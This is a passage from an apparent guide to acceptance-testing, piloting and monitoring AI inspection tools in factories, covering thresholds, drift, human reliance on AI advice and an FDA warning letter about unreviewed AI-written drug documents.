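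Butt and colleagues don't examine what happens to the cases the model leaves undecided, which could cancel out the gain. If a tool is wrong in 4% of cases, and abstaining on a tenth of all cases cuts its error rate on the rest by 48%, that rate falls to 2.1%. The undecided cases are likely to be hard for people too. If inspectors get 20% of them wrong, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 2.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.9%, almost the same as without abstention. *READY or Not* (2026) argues for this reason that the abstention rate can't show whether a system is acceptable, and that a test should include the human review.

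Abstentions should also count as a cost. When Zhang and colleagues treated them as free, the model with the lowest apparent cost had a miss rate of zero but left 20% of the defective items unjudged. A tool that always answered "undecided" would then have no cost at all. They suggest charging each abstention at the cost of a manual check.

A cautious threshold can make an accurate tool refer most of its correct answers to a person. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) built a classifier that identified six kinds of steel surface defect with 99.26% accuracy. Their system referred an image to a person if the classifier's confidence was below 0.90 or if its two most likely answers were within 0.10 of each other. The second condition was redundant, because the top answer's confidence can't exceed 0.55 when the next answer is that close. The system decided only 33 of about 270 test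 images by itself. It referred both of the classifier's errors, but also about 235 correct answers.

All 33 automatic decisions were right, but the 95% interval for their accuracy starts at 89%, so the test doesn't show that they are more reliable than the classifier's other answers. A classifier that is right 99% of the time but whose confidence rarely exceeds 90% is badly calibrated. Even a cut-off that seems sensible is of little use until someone has checked it against validation data. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya recommend recalibrating both cut-offs before using the system in production.

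Abstentions may also be concentrated in one subgroup. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which deals with decisions about people, explains that model uncertainty tends to be highest for groups with little training data, so abstention can widen the gap in accuracy between groups. Similarly, a tool might assess most castings from an old supplier itself but refer nearly all castings from a new supplier to human inspectors. If the new supplier's castings went mainly to one site, the inspectors there could be overwhelmed even though the average abstention rate looked fine.

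### Errors in predicted quantities

Some tools predict a number, such as the length of a moulded part after it cools. Whether the prediction is accurate enough depends on the part's tolerance, so a percentage error alone is little help in judging it. Suppose the part should be 100 mm long and the tool's errors have a standard deviation of 0.02 mm, or 0.02% of the length. This is excellent if the tolerance is ±0.2 mm. But if the tolerance is ±0.05 mm, about 1.2% of the parts that the tool predicts to be exactly 100 mm will be outside it, and at ±0.02 mm, about 32% will be.

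The acceptance threshold should therefore limit the error as a share of the tolerance. Factories already judge measuring equipment this way. For example, the forum user expected measurements of master parts to repeat to within 10% of the tolerance. In its standard on acceptance tests for vision systems that classify parts, the German engineers' association VDI (2017) notes that measuring systems have established procedures for deciding from their measurement uncertainty whether they suit a task.

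The operating threshold has to allow for the error as well. With the casting costs from before, the company should reject a part if it has more than a 7.4% chance of being out of tolerance. For a tolerance of ±0.05 mm and a standard deviation of 0.02 mm, a part reaches that probability when its predicted length is 0.029 mm inside the limit. The company should therefore accept only parts with a predicted length within 0.021 mm of nominal. Engineers call the margin inside each limit a guard band. They often set its width by rule of thumb, and *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework* treats such bands as rough approximations to the cost rule.

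### Why thresholds are fixed before the test

If a company sets the acceptance threshold after seeing the result, it can always choose one that the tool has met. Choosing the operating threshold on the test cases is a subtler mistake. It can make a tool appear to catch every fault, because the company can set the threshold below the lowest score the tool gave to any fault in the set.

*Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) describes a first stage that flagged all 20 defective fabric images, but the researchers had chosen its threshold using those same images. The threshold was 7.7 times lower than the one they first derived from normal fabric, and the first stage also flagged 49.3% of the 229 sound images. The researchers warn against treating 20 out of 20 as an independent estimate. A threshold set just low enough to catch 20 defects would be expected to miss about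 one new defect in 21, even if the new defects came from the same source.

The way a threshold is chosen can also determine the false-alarm rate measured on the same data. *Algorithms for Detecting Shape Defects in Concentrated Solar Power Plant Components* (2026) first used a limit derived from theory, which flagged every defective solar collector but also almost all the sound ones. The researchers replaced it with 31.67 mm, the value that 95% of the sound collectors stayed below. As the paper acknowledges, this choice guaranteed a 5% false-alarm rate on those collectors, so estimating the rate in use would require testing new ones.

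The same can happen with a model's other settings. Park and Lee tried six values for the friction between the bone plate and the rollers of the test rig, and kept 0.1 because it agreed best with the bench tests. They then used the same tests to show that the simulation was within 5%. The largest error would have been 9% with a friction value of 0.05 and 7% with 0.2, so the simulation would have failed with either. The value of 0.1 may well be realistic, but a test on plates that weren't used to choose it would be better evidence.

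A company should therefore choose the operating threshold on validation data and write both thresholds into the test plan before running the test. If the tool fails, the company can change the operating threshold or the model, but it needs new test cases to try again. The plan should also include the cost estimates. The drawing reviewer is worth using only if a missed fault costs more than $1,260. If the company had estimated $1,000 and the tool had failed, a manager who wanted it approved could reverse the result by finding reasons to raise the estimate to $1,500.

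## What do human review and monitoring catch once the tool is in use?

After a tool passes its acceptance test, a company can introduce it in stages to limit the harm from anything the test didn't cover. The company first runs the tool alongside the old process without acting on its output, then acts on the output in a few trial lots, and finally uses the tool routinely while checking a sample of its output. Each stage also supplies new cases with reference answers.

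### Silent running and trial lots

In silent running, the tool handles real cases but nobody acts on its verdicts. The company's current drawing reviewers, who catch 85% of faults and wrongly flag 3% of sound drawings, keep working without seeing what the AI reviewer flagged. If the human and AI reviewers make independent errors on 10,000 drawings, of which 200 are faulty, the expected results are as follows.

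| | Faulty drawings | Sound drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 156 | 18 |
| Only the AI reviewer flags | 28 | 570 |
| Only the present reviewers flag | 14 | 276 |
| Neither flags | 2 | 8,936 |

An expert who examines every drawing flagged by the present reviewers or the AI reviewer looks at 1,062 drawings instead of 10,000 and finds 198 of the 200 faults. The company can also estimate how many faults remain unfound. The present reviewers caught 156 of the 184 faults that the AI reviewer found, or 85%. If they catch 85% of all faults, and they caught 170, there are about 200 in total. This estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for both people and AI to find.

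Silent running can't show whether recommended machine settings work, because nobody applies them, so the factory needs to run trial lots. It might make three lots of 100 parts on different days, with different deliveries of material, and measure every part before shipping any. If all 300 are good, it can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below 1%, provided the lots are typical of normal production. Similarly, to test a tool that accepts or rejects parts, the factory can let it release parts from one line while inspectors recheck everything it releases.

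A pilot can reveal that a tool performs poorly on a particular product variant. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* describes a cooker-hood pilot in which the defect-detection module was only about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods. Human inspectors could check the white hoods until the developers fixed the problem. In the same pilot, checking time fell from 82 to 61 seconds per hood.

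### Misses among the unflagged cases

In routine use, engineers normally open only the drawings that the AI reviewer flags. Out of 10,000 drawings, it flags 772, of which 184 are faulty, and passes 9,228, of which 16 are faulty. The engineers therefore find only faults in flagged drawings, and their records contain none of the tool's misses, however many there are. If its sensitivity fell from 92% to 70%, flags would drop only from 772 to 728, while misses would rise from 16 to 60.

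*Managing human-AI collaborations within Industry 5.0 scenarios via knowledge graphs* describes an injection-moulding line where an AI vision system checks the parts first and sends those it rejects or classifies with low confidence to an operator for a second check. The system can also learn from the operators' feedback. This is a sensible use of the operators' time, but they never see defective parts that the system passes with high confidence, so it can't learn from those mistakes.

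Obvious failures can be a minority of all failures. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested language models on writing simulations of mechanical systems. On average, the eight best open-weight models produced no working simulation in 9.9% of tasks. In another 17.1%, the simulation ran but contained physical or kinematic errors. An engineer who checked only the simulations that failed to run would find 37% of the faulty ones.

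The company therefore also has to check a sample of unflagged drawings to estimate how many faults get through. In this example, such checks are a poor way to catch faults. With 16 misses among 9,228 unflagged drawings, engineers would check about 580 for each miss they found. At $60 a check, that is nearly $35,000 per miss, more than four times the $8,000 that a miss costs on average.

Suppose the engineers check 2,000 randomly chosen unflagged drawings and find three faults. That suggests the tool missed about 14 faults among all 9,228 unflagged drawings, for a sensitivity of 184 / (184 + 14) = 93%. But the 95% interval for the number of missed faults runs from about 3 to 40, so the sensitivity could be from 82% to 98%.

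If the tool scores each drawing, the engineers can check more of the drawings that score just below the operating threshold. Suppose the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged drawings contain ten of the 16 misses. Engineers would find one miss per 100 checks in that group, compared with one per 1,371 among the rest. They can weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling, but they still have to check some low-scoring drawings, because those contain the faults the tool missed by the widest margin.

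Scrap reports and customer complaints reveal faults the tool missed without extra checking, but they arrive late and mostly concern faults that caused noticeable problems. A company that relies on sampled checks also has to keep people who can recognise a fault without the tool. Stan (2026), in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*, reports that Ford brought back 350 experienced engineers after its AI quality systems fell short. Ford then came first in JD Power's quality ranking for the first time in 16 years, but the ranking alone doesn't show how much the rehired engineers contributed.

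### Monitoring for drift

A tool's performance can change gradually after release, as lamps age or suppliers alter their processes. Engineers can monitor the inputs without knowing the correct answers. They might track the brightness and sharpness of photographs, or the share of drawings from each supplier. An unusual value is a reason to check a sample of the tool's recommendations, though it doesn't prove that the tool is making more mistakes.

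Engineers can also track results, such as the number of flags, on a control chart, which plots a measurement over time between two limits that it should rarely cross if nothing has changed. If the AI reviewer handles 500 drawings a week, it should flag about 39, with a standard deviation of 6. They usually set the limits three standard deviations either side of the average, here at about 21 and 56.

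If the counts roughly follow a normal distribution, a stable process crosses these limits by chance in 0.27% of weeks, or about once every seven years. A company with 20 such charts, one for each product or site, should expect a false alarm about every 19 weeks. If it narrowed the limits to two standard deviations, it would get almost one false alarm a week, and staff might stop investigating alarms.

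If the false-flag rate doubled to 12%, the expected number of flags would rise from 39 to 68, and the chart would probably show a problem in the first week. But a fall in sensitivity from 92% to 70% would lower the expected number only to 36, well within the chart's limits. Sampled checks would also be slow to detect this fall. Engineers checking 50 unflagged drawings a week would find about one miss every 12 weeks before the fall and one every three weeks after it.

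A quicker method is to run a fixed set of known cases through the tool every week. With 100 faulty drawings, a fall from about 92 catches to 70 would be obvious. For a camera system, the known cases should be real parts, like master parts, because stored photographs wouldn't reveal a dirty lens or an ageing lamp. The weekly cases should be separate from the reference dataset, so that frequent use doesn't leak the acceptance test. They can't show how the tool handles new kinds of fault, so the company still needs fresh samples from production. Comparing results between sites also helps, as it did with the tool that under-rated incidents at a packaging site.

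### A benchmark with gradual drift

*Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (Weatherly and Lin, May 2026) describes a benchmark of how well anomaly detectors keep up with gradual change. Weatherly and Lin altered photographs of magnetic tiles in ten steps of increasing severity, separately for colour, blur and geometry. In the colour series, they changed brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5% in the first step and by 45% to 50% in the last. The geometric series combined rotation of up to 20° with shifting, scaling and shearing.

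The detectors learned from pictures of undamaged tiles, one step at a time. After the last step, Weatherly and Lin tested them on all ten steps and averaged the results. PatchCore and EfficientAD could also reuse 100 pictures from earlier steps to help them retain what they had learned.

| Detector | AUROC, colour | AUROC, blur | AUROC, geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSaur | 92.8% | 89.1% | 51.9% |
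| PatchCore | 83.6% | 83.2% | 50.9% |
| UCAD | 56.6% | 58.2% | 48.0% |
| EfficientAD | 56.5% | 56.6% | 51.0% |
| IUF | 52.1% | 51.6% | 52.5% |
| DNE | 52.0% | 55.5% | 48.0% |

DINOSaur, Weatherly and Lin's own method, did best on colour and blur. DNE, IUF and UCAD were designed to learn from changing data, yet they did much worse than PatchCore on both. No detector did noticeably better than chance on geometry, so a factory whose camera can move may be better off fixing the camera in place than relying on retraining.

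A detector could miss many defective tiles even when it had one of the better AUROC figures. Weatherly and Lin also set each detector's operating threshold at the 97.5th percentile of its training scores. At that threshold, DINOSaur caught 86.1% of the defective tiles in the colour series, 67.6% in the blur series and only 5.0% in the geometric series. PatchCore caught 53.0%, 68.5% and 4.2%, respectively.

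This benchmark doesn't show how fast a detector gets worse when nobody updates it, because every detector trained on every step. The drift is also artificial and affects only the photographs. On a real line, a worn tool might gradually leave rougher edges on the parts themselves. A detector that kept retraining on recent "sound" parts could learn to accept edges that inspectors would have rejected a year earlier. DINOSaur can adapt to new conditions in under 30 seconds on a small factory computer, but checking that it still rejects the right parts would take much longer.

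### When to repeat the test

A company can list in advance the changes that require a new test. Not all of them require the whole reference dataset.

| Change | What may be different | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's model update | Any of the tool's verdicts | The whole reference dataset |
| New camera, lens or lamp | How sound and faulty parts look | Real parts photographed with the new equipment |
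| New material or supplier | Colour, texture and types of defect | A new subgroup with its own faulty parts |
| New cutting tool or mould | Surface marks, burrs and dimensions | Parts made with it, including trial lots of any recommended settings |
| New site | Several conditions at once | Silent running there, then a test on local cases |
| New acceptance limits for parts | The reference answers | Relabelled cases near the old and new limits |

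The company should also repeat the test if a control chart shows an unexplained change, or if sampled checks suggest the tool no longer meets its acceptance threshold. Because a hosted model can change unnoticed, the company's contract can require the vendor to give notice of updates and keep the old version available. The weekly set of known cases provides some protection if the vendor forgets to give notice.

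### Refreshing the reference dataset

Retesting with an old dataset eventually becomes misleading, because products change and developers learn which cases it contains. But a new dataset may be easier or harder, so the company can't directly compare scores on the two. To make the scores comparable, it can keep some cases in both versions and, if possible, run the old tool on the new cases.

Suppose tool A catches 276 of the 300 faults in version 1 of a reference dataset, or 92%. Version 2 keeps 240 of those faults and replaces the other 60 with faults from a new supplier. Tool B catches 270 of the 300 faults in version 2, or 90%, so B seems slightly worse than A.

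| Faults in version 2 | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 240 kept from version 1 | 221 (92%) | 228 (95%) |
| 60 from the new supplier | 36 (60%) | 42 (70%) |
| All 300 | 257 (86%) | 270 (90%) |

Tool B scores higher than tool A on both groups. Its overall score is lower than A's old score only because version 2 is harder. If the vendor has withdrawn tool A, the company can still compare the two tools on the 240 shared faults, provided it saved A's answer to each case.

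Sampled checks and silent running both supply new cases, but the company should record where each one came from. If it added 60 faults to the reference dataset because tool A had missed them, A would score zero on them. Another tool with the same sensitivity but different weaknesses would catch many of them and wrongly look much better. Such cases can show whether an update has fixed a known problem, but the main score should come from cases chosen without regard to the tool's verdict.

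Engineers can also use a refresh to correct wrong reference answers. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, the best proprietary model's answers revealed roughly as many human errors in the tasks and reference solutions as the model itself made on the first two levels of difficulty. Engineers should therefore recheck cases where a good tool disagrees with the reference, along with some where the two agree. If they recheck only the disagreements, almost every correction will raise the tool's score. After correcting an answer, they can rescore older tools' saved results against it.

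### What people do with AI advice

The drawing reviewer's 92% sensitivity is the share of faults it flags, but an engineer still has to recognise each flagged fault. About three-quarters of the flags are false, so engineers may get used to dismissing them. If they wrongly dismissed 10% of the true flags, another 18 faults would get through, for a total of 34, compared with the 30 that the company's present reviewers miss.

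In the most relevant experiment on inspectors, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland judged photographs of 200 circuit boards, of which 28 were defective (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*). All the workers saw an AI quality score for each board, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that highlighted suspicious areas.

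| | AI alone | Workers with score | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | – | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Defective boards caught | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |

Workers who saw only the score corrected most of the AI's mistakes and still did worse than the AI alone. The AI's detection rate and balanced accuracy imply that it was wrong on five of the 200 boards. On average, these workers corrected about four of the five but wrongly overruled 6.5% of the 195 correct verdicts, which added nearly 13 new mistakes. Workers with heatmaps added fewer than three and were no slower. The correction rates are less certain than the other results because each worker saw the same five wrong verdicts.

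Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) found that highlights can also mislead people. Their study, *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, simulated a chocolate factory in two experiments, each with 30 people from a university's volunteer pool. Participants had up to five seconds to decide whether a mould of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty one. They always saw a simulated AI verdict first, and in half of each experiment a red box marked the supposed fault.

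In the second, harder experiment, people working without boxes missed 43% of the faults when the AI had wrongly passed the mould. They also missed 33% when the AI had correctly called the mould faulty without showing where the fault was. Following bad advice can therefore explain only part of the problem, and much of it was the difficulty of finding a small crack in five seconds.

A box in the right place cut misses from 33% to 2%. When the AI was right that a mould was faulty but the box marked the wrong bar, misses rose from 29% to 54%. Eye tracking showed that people spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault in 54% of these trials, compared with 75% without a box. A company that shows inspectors heatmaps should therefore test whether the highlights are in the right place as well as whether the verdicts are right.

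Engineers choosing between designs may instead ignore good advice. Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025), in *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, asked 90 participants to choose the better of two jet-engine brackets with help from a simulated AI. Participants could inspect each bracket and see its mass and how far it would move under load, and some also saw its estimated manufacturing time. Participants followed correct suggestions less often than expected, and often chose a worse bracket as a result. Showing a similar design as an explanation made no detectable difference.

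Bad advice had a much larger effect on radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The Siemens workers resisted wrong verdicts better, possibly because a missing component on a circuit board is easier to verify than a mammogram rating.

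The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. In a factory, an inspector could be less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if accepting its verdict takes one click but overruling it means filling in a form.

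These experiments were short, and behaviour may change over months of use. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* reports that teams designing truss bridges with AI help did better than other teams at first, but later did no better or even worse. It also reports that people often blamed themselves when the AI performed badly, and kept following its poor advice. Müller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on reliable cues and made more mistakes in the rare cases when those cues were wrong. People could therefore review a more accurate tool's recommendations less carefully.

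A company can test its reviewers by occasionally adding drawings with known faults to their normal work, some with a correct AI verdict and some with a wrong one. It has to remove these drawings before anyone makes the parts. Draft Annex 22 would likewise require drug makers to monitor people who make decisions with a model's help.

### The FDA's warning letter

The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter of 2 April to a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs, including remedies for shingles and genital herpes. The company had told inspectors that it used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. It had not reviewed these documents to check that they were accurate and complied with manufacturing rules.

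The company had also distributed its drugs without validating the manufacturing process, so it had no evidence that the process reliably produced drugs of the required quality. It told the inspectors it didn't know the law required validation, because the AI agent had never mentioned it. The FDA said that if the company resumed production, an authorised person in its quality unit would have to review and clear any AI output used for this kind of work.

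The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), notes that earlier FDA warning letters about AI concerned whether an AI system was itself a medical device. The letter it discusses extends the agency's scrutiny to how manufacturers use AI. But AI was only one of the problems at the company that received the letter. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the factory, and the company had released drugs without testing them for harmful microbes.

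The company needed to compare the AI-written documents with a list of legal requirements from another source. Reading the documents more carefully might not have revealed the missing validation, because a reviewer can easily overlook a requirement they don't mention.
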